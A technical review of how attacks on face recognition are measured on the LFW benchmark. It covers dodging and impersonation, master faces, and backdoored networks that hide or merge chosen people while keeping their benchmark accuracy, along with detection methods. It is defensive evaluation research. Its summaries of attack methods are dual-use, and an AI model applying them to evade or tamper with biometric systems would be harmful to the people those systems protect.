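If the attacker alters only the matched pairs, the ordinary FMR replaces the impersonation rate. If the system in the example above correctly rejects all 3,000 mismatched pairs, its accuracy falls from 95% to 65%. This 30-point drop is half the drop in acceptance.

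If the attack made the system reject every matched pair, the system would still be right on the 3,000 mismatched pairs, so its accuracy would be 50%. Accuracy can fall below 50% only if the system also accepts some mismatched pairs.

*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports both the success rate and the drop in accuracy for an impersonation attack. The attack succeeded 54% of the time against one network, whose accuracy fell 45 points, from 92% to 47%. It succeeded 27% of the time against another, whose accuracy fell 22 points, from 98% to 76%. Mistaking the drop in accuracy for the success rate would understate the attack's success against both networks.

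**Refitting the threshold.** These calculations assume that the threshold stays where it was before the attack. LFW's ten-fold procedure chooses a new threshold from the pairs in the training folds, and if those pairs are altered too, the threshold adapts to the attack. The table shows what can happen, using invented scores and an original threshold of 0.40:

| Attack | Matched pairs score | Mismatched pairs score | Accuracy at 0.40 | Accuracy after refitting |
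|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 to 0.80 | below 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| Dodging | 0.20 to 0.30 | below 0.10 | 50% | 100% |
| Dodging and impersonation | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0% | 50% |

In the second row, the attack succeeds on every matched pair at the original threshold. But the matched pairs still score higher than the mismatched ones, so a new threshold of 0.15 separates them perfectly and the attack seems to have failed. In the third row, the matched pairs score lower than the mismatched ones, so a refitted threshold gives at most 50% accuracy, by accepting every pair or rejecting every pair.

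Accuracy computed with a threshold refitted after the attack measures how well the scores still separate same-person pairs from different-person pairs. An installed system could perform differently, because its operator set the threshold before the attack and doesn't know which photographs are altered.

### TALFW, a ready-made set of attacked pairs

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng (2020) published Transferable Adversarial Labeled Faces in the Wild (TALFW), a version of LFW with the alterations already made. It uses the same 6,000 pairs, but 4,069 of the 7,701 photographs in them have alterations that people can barely see. Zhong and Deng chose which photographs to alter so that as few as possible would affect as many pairs as possible. They made the alterations using their own private networks, so TALFW is a transfer attack on anyone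 else's system.

They tested published networks, commercial services and several defenses on both sets:

| System | LFW accuracy (%) | TALFW accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Center Loss | 98.78 | 70.65 |
| SphereFace | 99.27 | 62.47 |
| VGGFace2 | 99.43 | 71.47 |
| ArcFace, small network | 99.35 | 50.77 |
| ArcFace, large network | 99.82 | 63.45 |
| Amazon | 99.47 | 69.28 |
| Microsoft | 98.12 | 70.93 |
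| Baidu | 97.72 | 72.07 |
| Face++ | 96.95 | 73.90 |
| Network without a defense | 99.78 | 54.15 |
| Same design, with blurred photographs | 99.57 | 77.95 |
| Same design, with adversarial training | 99.62 | 82.17 |

The large ArcFace network made 11 mistakes on LFW and 2,193 on TALFW. The four commercial services ranked in exactly the opposite order on the two sets, with Amazon first on LFW and last on TALFW. Four services are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to expect the most accurate service to be the most resistant to attack.

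Zhong and Deng write that TALFW's evaluation protocol is exactly the same as LFW's. Taken literally, this means refitting the threshold on the altered photographs. The results fit this reading. Altered photographs appear in both matched and mismatched pairs, so a fixed threshold could have produced accuracies well below 50%, but no published score is that low.

The large ArcFace network's accuracy was 63.45%. The remaining 36.55% is therefore the average of its two error rates, at a threshold that probably suits the altered pairs, and not the share of attacks that succeeded. The network would probably have made more mistakes at the threshold it uses for ordinary photographs.

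Zhong and Deng reported attack success rates from a separate test. They paired each of 100 photographs with each of 100 photographs of other people, none of them from LFW, making 10,000 mismatched pairs. For the published networks, they set the threshold at a false match rate of one in 1,000, measured on LFW's ordinary pairs. LFW has too few mismatched pairs to set such a threshold precisely.

For Face++, they used the thresholds that the service provides. At an FMR of one in 1,000, between 80% and 88% of their impersonation attempts against it succeeded. Yet Face++ had the best TALFW accuracy of the four services, at 73.90%. The photographs and attacks weren't identical, but the same service can look very different depending on the measure.

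TALFW is easy to use because a program that scores LFW needs only a different folder of photographs. Wu and colleagues included it in their study of identity overlap. The average accuracy in that study was about the same as the large ArcFace network's in 2020.

Other papers have used it to test defenses. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) followed LFW's protocol and tried to cancel the alterations before sending the photographs to the same four commercial services. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports the equal error rate instead of accuracy. If the tester calculates that rate from the altered pairs, the threshold also adapts to the attack.

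Both papers found that adversarial training made almost no difference on TALFW, but Zhong and Deng found that it raised accuracy from 54.15% to 82.17%, probably because they trained their network on photographs altered by a method closely related to the one used to make TALFW. A defense can do well on this set by learning to handle one family of alterations. The photographs haven't changed since 2020, so a good score doesn't show that a system would resist a newer attack, or an attacker who knew about the defense.

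### Three recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still differ in their pairs, thresholds and formulas. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) uses the plain impersonation formula, which is the share of altered faces whose similarity to the target is above the threshold. Its pairs come from FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, rather than from LFW. The threshold is set at a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100, so about one in 100 ordinary mismatched pairs would also count as a success. The paper reports an average success rate of 84.86% across several networks.

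Kim and colleagues use LFW's photographs, but not its mismatched pairs. They pair each target photograph with a face generated to match it. An attack succeeds if the system accepts the pair and the generated face has an attribute that the target lacks. For example, a face generated to match a woman might have to look male, as judged by a separate program. To get the success rate, they divide the number of successes by the number of target photographs without that attribute. The attribute requirement can only lower this rate, so their 91.45% against Amazon may understate how often the service accepted the faces. For published networks, they use the threshold with the highest accuracy on each collection, and for Amazon they use two thresholds the company recommends, 0.8 and 0.99.

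In *AuraMask*, Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues (2026) study dodging as privacy protection and develop photo filters that resemble Instagram's but also stop face recognition from working. On LFW, they report recall, the share of matched pairs that a network still accepts at its own tuned threshold. The failure rate under attack is one minus the recall. They use 1,100 matched pairs from a list of 2,200 pairs, the same size as View 1's training list, so their figures aren't directly comparable with results on the 3,000 matched pairs in View 2.

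A second test, on another collection of Flickr photographs, compares each filtered photograph with its own original. Before filtering, the two are identical, so every pair matches. The share of pairs that fail to match after filtering therefore equals the attack's success rate among pairs that were first accepted. This is a harder test of dodging than an LFW pair, because the two photographs in an LFW pair already differ before filtering.

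The choice of comparison photograph may change which method looks better. ArcFace matched 97.4% of photographs altered by LowKey, an earlier privacy tool, to their own originals, but only 1.1% to 8.7% of those altered by four new filters designed to work against more than one network. On the LFW pairs, however, LowKey and these filters were about equally effective. The two tests used different photo collections, so the comparison photograph may not be the only reason for the difference.

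Lagogiannis and colleagues also measured recall on LFW after altering both photographs in each pair. The filters protected people less when both photographs had the same filter. A success rate measured with only one photograph altered may therefore overstate how well a filter protects someone who uses it on every picture they post, if the person searching for them starts from one of those pictures.

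## How thresholds, controls and choice of pairs change attack success

Changing only the threshold can greatly change how often an attack succeeds on LFW's photographs. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, reran a 2024 impersonation attack against a network whose workings the attacker knew. The attack succeeded 96.77% of the time when the threshold was set for a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000, and 16.77% of the time when it was set for one in a million.

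The 2024 attack comes from Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, which shares one author, Jae Hong Seo, with the 2026 paper. The attacker submits 100 prepared faces to a system, notes how similar the system rates each one to an enrolled photograph, and uses those scores to generate a face that the system should accept. To a human eye, the generated face often looks little like the enrolled person. The 2026 attack works in the same way but estimates the target's embedding more precisely. This table compares the two on LFW:

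| Network attacked | Attack | FMR of one in 10,000 (%) | One in 100,000 (%) | One in a million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, known to the attacker | 2024 | 99.80 | 96.77 | 16.77 |
| | 2026 | 100 | 100 | 76.83 |
| TopoFR, unknown | 2024 | 98.83 | 91.57 | 24.13 |
| | 2026 | 100 | 100 | 89.27 |
| ViT-KPRPE, unknown | 2024 | 88.93 | 63.97 | 0.57 |
| | 2026 | 99.96 | 99.63 | 32.63 |

Against TopoFR, the two attacks' success rates differ by about one percentage point at an FMR of one in 10,000 and by 65 points at one in a million. At a loose threshold, a good attack and a much better one can have similar success rates because both succeed nearly every time.

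Most published results use even looser thresholds. *Breaking High Confidence* lists 13 earlier attacks on LFW, and eight of them have success rates between 94% and 98% at an FMR of one in 1,000. These eight attacks require different kinds of access. Four require the attacker to have the network, while another requires 4,000 similarity scores for each person. When Kim and colleagues limited this attack to 100 scores and tightened the FMR to one in 10,000, its success rate fell from 96.25% to 1.22%.

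The list gives two figures for the 2024 attack: 13.9% against Amazon's face comparison service at a confidence threshold of 90, and 99.60% at an operating point of "0", which the paper doesn't explain. The 99.60% almost certainly comes from an attack on an openly available network, because the 2024 paper's summary gives success rates above 96% against one such network, CosFace, and above 20% against Amazon. So the gap between the two figures reflects a change of target as well as threshold.

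### What a confidence of 99 means

Amazon's service returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each pair of faces. Its default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for police work. The attacks had these success rates on LFW:

| Attack | Confidence 80 (%) | Confidence 90 (%) | Confidence 99 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as first published | 27.0 | 13.9 | not given |
| 2024, rerun in 2026 | 21.13 | 9.27 | 0.33 |
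| 2026, with the 2024 image generator | 99.67 | 98.20 | 56.10 |
| 2026, complete | 99.90 | 99.83 | 92.80 |

A confidence score describes a single pair of photographs, so a threshold of 99 doesn't mean that one stranger in 100 gets through. The FMR is the share of mismatched pairs that a system accepts. To find it at a threshold of 99, someone would have to submit far more mismatched pairs than the 3,000 in LFW and count how many reach that score.

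Equal steps in confidence aren't equal steps in similarity either. Amazon doesn't publish its formula, so the researchers approximated it with an S-shaped curve. On that curve, a confidence of 80 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.31, 90 to 0.34 and 98 to 0.43. The curve levels off at about 99, so it can't be used to find the similarity that the police threshold requires. Its shape may explain why raising the threshold from 80 to 90 makes little difference to the 2026 attack and raising it from 90 to 99 makes much more.

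The 2025 attack by Kim and colleagues, which generates faces with chosen attributes, is also sensitive to the threshold. It succeeded more than 93% of the time at Amazon's default threshold, but at most 13.7% of its pairs scored above 99.

Commercial services also change over time. The rerun of the 2024 attack did worse than the original at both thresholds. Kim and colleagues, who used version 7 in March 2026, suspect that Amazon had replaced its face model since the original experiments, which probably used version 6. A success rate against a commercial service therefore needs a date and, if possible, a version number.

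### Finding a one-in-a-million threshold

For the open networks, Kim and colleagues needed a threshold at an FMR of one in a million. LFW has too few mismatched pairs to set one, so they used CASIA-WebFace, which has photographs of 10,572 people. They chose 4,096 people at random, selected one photograph of each and compared every photograph with every other, which gives about 8.4 million mismatched pairs. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the thresholds.

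At a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, each draw allows about eight false matches, so the threshold depends on a few very high scores. For ViT-KPRPE, the threshold rises by about 0.05 each time the FMR becomes ten times stricter, from 0.139 at one in 100 to 0.301 at one in 100,000. It then jumps to 0.520 at one in a million, which looks odd. The other networks show a similar jump.

One plausible cause is that CASIA-WebFace lists some people under two names. A pair with one photograph from each name would count as mismatched but score like a matched pair. With about 56 such duplicates among the 10,572 people, an average draw would include eight, enough to fill the allowance. Repeating the draw wouldn't help, because the same duplicates would keep turning up.

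If this is the cause, the real threshold for one in a million is lower than 0.520, and the attacks would succeed more often than the paper reports. Kim and colleagues also think their success rates are conservative, but for a different reason. At looser FMRs, CASIA-WebFace usually gives thresholds at least as high as LFW's. For ViT-KPRPE at one in 1,000, the threshold is 0.193 on CASIA-WebFace and 0.167 on LFW. However, CASIA-WebFace consists of celebrities, some of whom may be in the networks' training data, and such overlap can make a strict threshold too low.

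The chosen thresholds reject many honest users. At its one-in-a-million threshold, ArcFace accepts 94.47% of matched pairs in LFW but only 34.23% in AgeDB, a collection of photographs of people at different ages. Few operators would accept that many rejections, so the attack success rates at this threshold may not describe a system that anyone would install.

### Subtracting what a plain patch does

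Any sticker on the forehead makes a face harder to recognize. To measure how much a particular design adds to this effect, researchers need a control, which is a simpler alteration tested on the same pairs.

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, designed a gray forehead patch for dodging, using only ArcFace's similarity scores. They tested it on LFW against ArcFace and two networks they hadn't used in the design. They also tested a rectangle with no design and a patch showing a stranger's forehead. The last two rows of this table subtract each control from the designed patch:

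| Alteration | ArcFace (%) | FaceNet (%) | SphereFace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray rectangle | 2.3 | 15.9 | 29.4 |
| Stranger's forehead | 5.7 | 68.2 | 58.1 |
| Designed patch | 80.7 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| Gain over the rectangle (points) | 78.4 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Gain over the forehead (points) | 75.0 | 18.2 | 40.8 |

The patch has a higher success rate on the two unfamiliar networks than on ArcFace, but much of that success doesn't depend on its design. FaceNet fails on 68.2% of pairs when someone wears a patch showing a stranger's forehead, and the designed patch adds only 18.2 percentage points.

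The gain in points has its own weakness, because a control that already succeeds often leaves little room for improvement. A second measure allows for this. If the attack succeeds on a share *a* of the pairs and the control on a share *c*, then among the pairs that the control left correctly matched, the attack succeeds on at least

$$\frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

The designed patch defeats 97% of the SphereFace pairs that survive the control, a pasted forehead (40.8 ÷ 41.9). The share is 80% for ArcFace and 57% for FaceNet. The SphereFace share is high even though the patch adds only 40.8 points, because only 41.9% of pairs survive the forehead.

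The paper also tested simpler designs against FaceNet. A colored patch succeeded on 58.2% of LFW pairs, an asymmetrical one on 68.5%, and one made with a less thorough search on 68.7%. The control, the stranger's forehead, succeeded on 68.2%, and only the final design clearly beat it against FaceNet.

The paper's results table lists the first control as a gray rectangle, but the text and a caption describe random noise, which may disturb a network more than plain gray would. The paper also omits the threshold, the number of pairs and the failure rate on unaltered faces. It compares the patch with an earlier sticker that succeeded 76.3% of the time against FaceNet, but without those details, the ten-point difference could come from differences in test conditions.

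Kaznacheev and colleagues also printed the patch and filmed ten people wearing it. For each video frame, they checked whether a network rated anyone in LFW as more similar to the wearer than the wearer's own reference photographs were. ArcFace made this mistake in 63–66% of frames and FaceNet in 92–96%. These are identification errors, so the rates aren't comparable with the success rates on pairs. The paper gives no results for the same people with a bare forehead or a plain patch. Those results would matter most for FaceNet because it failed so easily in the digital test.

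Impersonation tests need a control too, since a system accepts some strangers without any attack. The threshold's FMR should predict how many, but the rate may differ for the pairs in the test. Ahmadieh and Karimian set their thresholds at an FMR of one in 100, then tried unaltered faces on the same pairs. Between 0.8% and 13.6% matched the target, depending on the network and the collection. Each collection had only five target photographs, with 200 faces tried against each, so one target who resembles many people could shift the result considerably. In the case with the highest rate for unaltered faces, they matched on 13.60% of pairs and the attack succeeded on 95.03%. Subtracting the nominal 1% instead of the measured rate would overstate the attack's contribution by more than 12 points.

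### Which photographs count as a trial

"Success rate on LFW" can refer to quite different tests. Lagogiannis and colleagues used 1,100 matched pairs instead of the standard 3,000, which makes their result less precise. For an attack that succeeds about half the time, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points with 1,100 independent pairs and 0.9 with 3,000. The pairs in the shorter list may also be easier or harder to attack. Kaznacheev and colleagues drew 100 people at random for one of their tests, which gives a standard error of up to five percentage points per run if each person supplies one trial.

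Attack success also depends on which photograph the generated face is compared with. Kim and colleagues enrolled the first photograph of each of LFW's 3,000 matched pairs and counted an attack as successful if the generated face matched that same photograph. They did not use the second photograph. A thief would find it harder to match a later photograph of the victim.

This probably explains why the attack did better on collections harder for ordinary verification. Against Amazon at a confidence of 99, it succeeded 92.80% of the time on LFW, 95.24% on CFP-FP, which pairs front views with side views, and 96.87% on AgeDB. The attack never had to overcome a difference in head angle or age. At the one-in-a-million threshold, ArcFace accepted 87.03% of the generated faces on AgeDB, compared with 34.23% of the genuine second photographs.

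### Master faces

Some attackers use a master face, a single picture meant to match as many people as possible, instead of choosing a particular victim. Researchers measure its success by its coverage, the share of people in a collection whom it matches.

*Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) introduced the first master faces. One, made with photographs from one fold of LFW, matched 30–35% of the enrolled people in that fold. It failed on MOBIO, a collection with more varied lighting and head angles. The study used loose thresholds, with FMRs of 1–3%.

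Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf (2022), in *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, used one photograph of each of LFW's 5,749 people. For each of six networks, they searched for nine generated faces that together matched as many of those people as possible:

| Network | LFW accuracy (%) | People matched by at least one of nine faces (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dlib | 99.38 | 63.92 |
| SphereFace | 99.22 | 44.15 |
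| FaceNet | 99.05 | 43.82 |
| MagFace | 99.83 | 8.63 |
| ElasticFace-Arc | 99.80 | 6.92 |
| ElasticFace-Cos | 99.82 | 6.40 |

Dlib's result isn't directly comparable with the others, because the researchers used its default threshold but set the rest at a false match rate of about one in 1,000. At that rate, nine photographs of ordinary strangers would match at most 0.9% of people on average, and the lowest figure in the table is seven times that.

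Part of the success comes from trying many faces. In a separate test with single master faces, Friedlander and colleagues generated faces at random with a program and kept the best. They ran the search on 4,038 people and measured coverage on the other 1,711. Against FaceNet, random search covered 9.94% of the new people and their own method covered 16.60%. Against Dlib, the figures were 4.73% and 21.56%, so their method contributed much more than it did against FaceNet.

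Single faces matched new people about as well as they matched the people used in the search. The nine-face results on LFW were not tested on new people, since the researchers counted matches among the same 5,749 people they had used in the search. On Racial Faces in-the-Wild, where they did keep some people out of the search, coverage for ElasticFace-Arc fell from 13.24% to 6.22%, while coverage for Dlib hardly changed. The LFW figures for the newest networks may therefore be too high for people outside the search.

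In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) took master faces from two earlier papers, which attackers had made for older networks, and tested them on six newer ones. At a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000, an average master face matched at most 0.07% of the people in LFW, whereas an ordinary stranger's photograph would match about 0.1%.

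The largest reported figure on any collection was 0.31%, but the same row of results gives 0.19% at a looser threshold. One of these numbers must be wrong, because a face can't match more people at a stricter threshold. Both are tiny, and the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

Friedlander and colleagues count everyone matched by any of nine faces, while Terhörst and colleagues average over faces, which partly explains why their results seem to differ by a factor of hundreds. For MagFace, 8.63% from nine faces is about 0.96% per face, compared with 0.05% per face for the images made for older networks. The remaining difference, a factor of about 19, comes mainly from whether the attacker made the faces for the network under attack. A master face can threaten a network that the attacker can test against, but there is little sign that it works on others.

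Terhörst and colleagues also argue that the threat should shrink as networks improve. They imagine a network that separates every person perfectly, and compare the number of people it could hold with the number that one master face could match. The first number grows much faster as embeddings get longer, so the share that one face can match becomes negligible. But this argument assumes there are no crowded regions, which master faces depend on. The researchers calculated the numbers only for embeddings of three to ten dimensions, extrapolated to 512, and advise using the results only as a rough guide.

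Coverage also depends on who is in the collection. *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), which Friedlander and colleagues extended, found that many of the best master faces looked like older people. The paper suggests that the embeddings of white men over 60 vary less, so one face can match more of them. Few of the master faces were women, in line with the low share of women in LFW. The same nine faces might cover a much smaller share of a population with a different demographic mix.

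### What a paper needs to state

Readers can compare two attack success rates only if both papers give these details:

- The threshold, the FMR it produces, and the photographs used to measure that FMR. For a commercial service, this means the confidence threshold, the version and the date.
- The results for unaltered photographs and for a simple control, on the same pairs and at the same threshold.
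- The exact list of pairs, the number of different people in it, and whether the system compares an altered face with its own original, the photograph under attack or another picture of the person.
- What the attacker knows, how many scores they may request, and how many faces they may try against each person.
- What the researchers divide by, and how they treat pairs that the system got wrong before the attack.

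Publishing the similarity score of every pair before and after the attack would be even more useful. Other researchers could then apply a stricter threshold or a different formula without repeating the attack.

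## Tampered models that keep their accuracy on the benchmark

An attacker who can tamper with a face recognition network can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes the network fail only in cases the attacker has chosen. Some backdoors respond to a visible pattern, such as a patch on the face. Others respond to particular people, so an unaltered photograph of one of them is enough to cause the error.

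Many developers download ready-made networks and judge them partly by their LFW accuracy. Researchers who study backdoors therefore tend to report both the attack success rate (ASR) on the cases the attacker chose and the clean accuracy on a standard test such as LFW. If clean accuracy hardly changes, a developer who relied on the benchmark would not notice the tampering.

### Backdoors aimed at particular people

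Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, tested two kinds of backdoor in a public version of FaceNet. One hides a person by stopping the network from matching two photographs of them, which amounts to permanent dodging. The other merges two people, so that the network matches a photograph of one to a photograph of the other and either person could use the other's passport.

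The researchers measured attack success on Pins Face Recognition, a collection of labeled faces separate from LFW. They set aside a tenth of each target's photographs, which they did not use to make the backdoor, and tested every possible pair among them. For merged people, each pair had one photograph of each person. They measured clean accuracy on LFW's 6,000 pairs with the standard ten-fold procedure. Each result is an average over 100 repetitions.

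Before tampering, the network scored 99.35% on LFW, or 39 mistakes. The table shows what happened afterwards:

| Backdoor | Attack success (%) | LFW accuracy afterwards (%) | Change in LFW mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random person hidden | 97.41 | 99.32 | +2 |
| One of ten celebrities hidden | 97.02–98.31 | 99.25–99.38 | −2 to +6 |
| All ten celebrities hidden | 96.39–97.81 | 98.87 | +29 |
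| Two random people merged | 94.82 | 99.30 | +3 |
| One of four celebrity pairs merged | 98.14–98.47 | 99.23–99.33 | +1 to +7 |
| All four celebrity pairs merged | 97.91–99.07 | 98.98 | +22 |

The highest success rate for a single merged pair was 98.47%, for Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, who look nothing alike. In eight of the 14 tests with a single celebrity or pair, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.05 percentage points or rose.

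For the tests on random people, Zehavi and colleagues excluded everyone who appears in LFW from the possible targets. They don't mention doing this for the named celebrities, and some of them, such as Leonardo DiCaprio, were already famous when the news photographs in LFW were taken. If a target was in the clean test, the backdoor would have caused a few mistakes there too. The overlap could therefore only make the loss of clean accuracy look larger than it was for everybody else.

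The results tables don't include the untampered network's failure rate on the same celebrity photographs, but it was probably low. The network made 39 mistakes on LFW, and even if all of them were false non-matches, it rejected only 1.3% of matched pairs. The Pins photographs may be harder, but not by enough to explain failure rates of 97%.

The success rates also depend on the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues repeated the random tests on FGLFW, a version of LFW with look-alike pairs that requires a stricter threshold. On FGLFW, hiding a person succeeded 99.48% of the time, up from 97.41%, while merging two people succeeded 77.48% of the time, down from 94.82%. A border gate uses a much stricter threshold than either test, so merging would probably succeed less often there, and hiding at least as often.

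### Other backdoors measured the same way

For an earlier backdoor, described in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021), Guo, Tondi and Barni trained a network to accept the attacker's face as a match for any other face. They removed 564 people from the training data because those people also appeared in LFW or in a second test set. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time and the network's clean accuracy was 94%, which would mean about 360 mistakes on LFW.

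Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, used both measures on LFW's own photographs. Their backdoors need a visible pattern, and any two people who wear it match each other. This table gives the results for a small patch in the corner of the face:

| Network | LFW accuracy, clean (%) | LFW accuracy, tampered (%) | Attack success on LFW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostFaceNetV2 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 100 |
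| MobileFaceNet | 99.6 | 99.5 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| RobFaceNet | 99.4 | 99.5 | 100 |

Three of the four tampered networks scored higher than the clean ones, probably because Le Roux and colleagues made the tampered networks by training the clean ones further. A developer choosing between the two versions of ResNet50 by LFW accuracy would have picked the tampered one.

The 100% success rate applies to patterns added digitally. When ten people held up a real sticky note as the pattern, an attack on a complete system succeeded about 70% of the time, but only about 20% of the time when the two photographs were taken on different days. Backdoors that respond to a person's face don't depend on how a pattern appears in a photograph, although Zehavi and colleagues tested theirs only on existing photographs.

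Testing a model's accuracy on unaltered images can reveal some backdoors. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that backdoor methods designed for a fixed list of known people work poorly in systems that must handle new faces. The resulting networks made so many errors on ordinary photographs that people would be unlikely to use them. A normal LFW score therefore rules out crude tampering that damages the whole network.

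### Why the LFW score barely moves

LFW's 3,000 matched pairs are spread over at most 1,680 people, or about 1.8 pairs per person. If a network failed completely on one of these people and worked as before on everyone else, its accuracy would fall by

$$\frac{1.8}{6000} \approx 0.03\%$$

or 0.03 percentage points. At FaceNet's accuracy of 99.35%, the standard error from chance alone is about 0.10 points, more than three times as large. Even at 99.8% it is 0.06 points.

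Being famous hardly changes this, because the sampling gives the most photographed people little extra weight. Hiding someone who appears in only one matched pair lowers accuracy by at most 0.017 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the target is in a matched pair. Hiding any of the 4,069 people with a single photograph doesn't lower accuracy on the benchmark, because the test has no matched pairs of them. The same is true of anyone who isn't in LFW.

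The test is even less likely to reveal that two people have been merged. LFW has 16.5 million possible pairs of people and the test uses 3,000 mismatched pairs, so the chance that it compares any particular two people is about one in 5,500. If it does, wrongly accepting them as a match would usually add one mistake.

A backdoor may also cause errors on people who aren't its targets. This probably explains most of the 29 extra mistakes the network made after Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities. Even if all ten were in LFW, at an average of 1.8 pairs each, they would account for only about 18. But a developer who saw only the final score of 98.87% would have little reason to suspect tampering, since Friedlander and colleagues measured 99.05% for an ordinary FaceNet network.

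### Checking people one at a time

Testers could calculate the false non-match rate (FNMR) separately for each person instead of averaging over everyone. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*. Their backdoors make a network mistake one chosen person, the impostor, for another, the victim, when the impostor wears a pattern. Some of their networks had high overall accuracy and a high attack success rate but no longer recognized the impostor or the victim without the pattern. The researchers therefore measured accuracy on each of those two people without the pattern. They knew whom to check because they had chosen the targets.

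The standard LFW test has too few pairs per person to detect tampering reliably by looking for people with a 100% failure rate. A flawless network would reject both of the mislabeled Jim O'Brien pairs, for example, so a tester would flag him although nothing was wrong with the network. One unusual photograph could cause the same false alarm if it appeared in both of a person's pairs.

More photographs of each person would solve this problem. Ten photographs of one person make 45 matched pairs, and a network that rejected nearly all of them would stand out. LFW has at least ten photographs of each of 158 people, so a tester could check those people by making every possible pair instead of using the standard list. Partial failures are harder to interpret, because some people's photographs vary more than others' in age, lighting or head angle.

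An operator could focus on checking the people who matter most, such as a company's employees or the people on a police watch list. Checking for a hidden person takes at least two photographs of that person, and a watch list may have only one. Checking for merged people means comparing everyone on the list with everyone else. For 5,000 people, that is about 12.5 million pairs, which is feasible because the network has to compute each embedding only once. But an employee may be merged with an outsider whose photograph the company doesn't have.

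Testers cannot run these checks on every possible target, because eight billion people form about 3 × 10¹⁹ pairs and no tester has photographs of everyone. A clean result applies only to the people tested, and an attacker can choose someone else.

### Comparing two networks

A developer who has a trusted copy of the original network can compare its checksum with the suspect copy's to see whether someone has changed the network. This doesn't help if the supplier says the suspect copy was retrained, because the two files should then differ anyway.

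The developer can also run both networks on the same pairs and compare their mistakes with McNemar's paired test. For the network with ten hidden celebrities, an increase from 39 mistakes to 68 would be significant however many mistakes the two versions shared. A single backdoor is much harder to detect this way. The largest average increase from a single backdoor was seven mistakes, which would be significant only if the tampered network got right at most one of the pairs that the original got wrong.

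A significant difference wouldn't prove tampering either, because harmless retraining can also change the number of mistakes, as it did for ArcFace in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Checking whether the new errors all involve the same person would be more informative, but that again requires enough photographs of that person. The method also depends on the trusted copy being clean.

Unnervik and colleagues propose running two independently trained networks side by side while the system is in use. A simple conversion, learned from ordinary face photographs, translates one network's embeddings into the other's format. If the two embeddings of the same photograph differ too much, the system raises an alarm. This avoids guessing the targets in advance, because the system checks each person who appears.

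The researchers tested ten combinations of networks in which at least one had a backdoor. The alarm threshold involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks:

| Ordinary photographs that raise an alarm (%) | Attack photographs missed, average (%) | Range across combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 14–91 |
| 1 | 22 | 1–49 |
| 5 | 4 | 0–13 |

At the middle setting, an airport gate would raise false alarms for about 10,000 of every million honest travelers and still miss about one attack in five. Running two networks also takes more computing power.

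Le Roux and colleagues write that this defense needs at least one network known to be clean. Unnervik and colleagues disagree, and their tests included pairs of networks that each had a different backdoor. But an alarm doesn't show which network was tampered with, so a developer can identify it only by trusting the other. Two networks with the same backdoor could give the same wrong answer and raise no alarm. Unnervik and colleagues tested only backdoors that respond to a pattern, so it isn't known how well the method would detect one that responds to a person's ordinary face.
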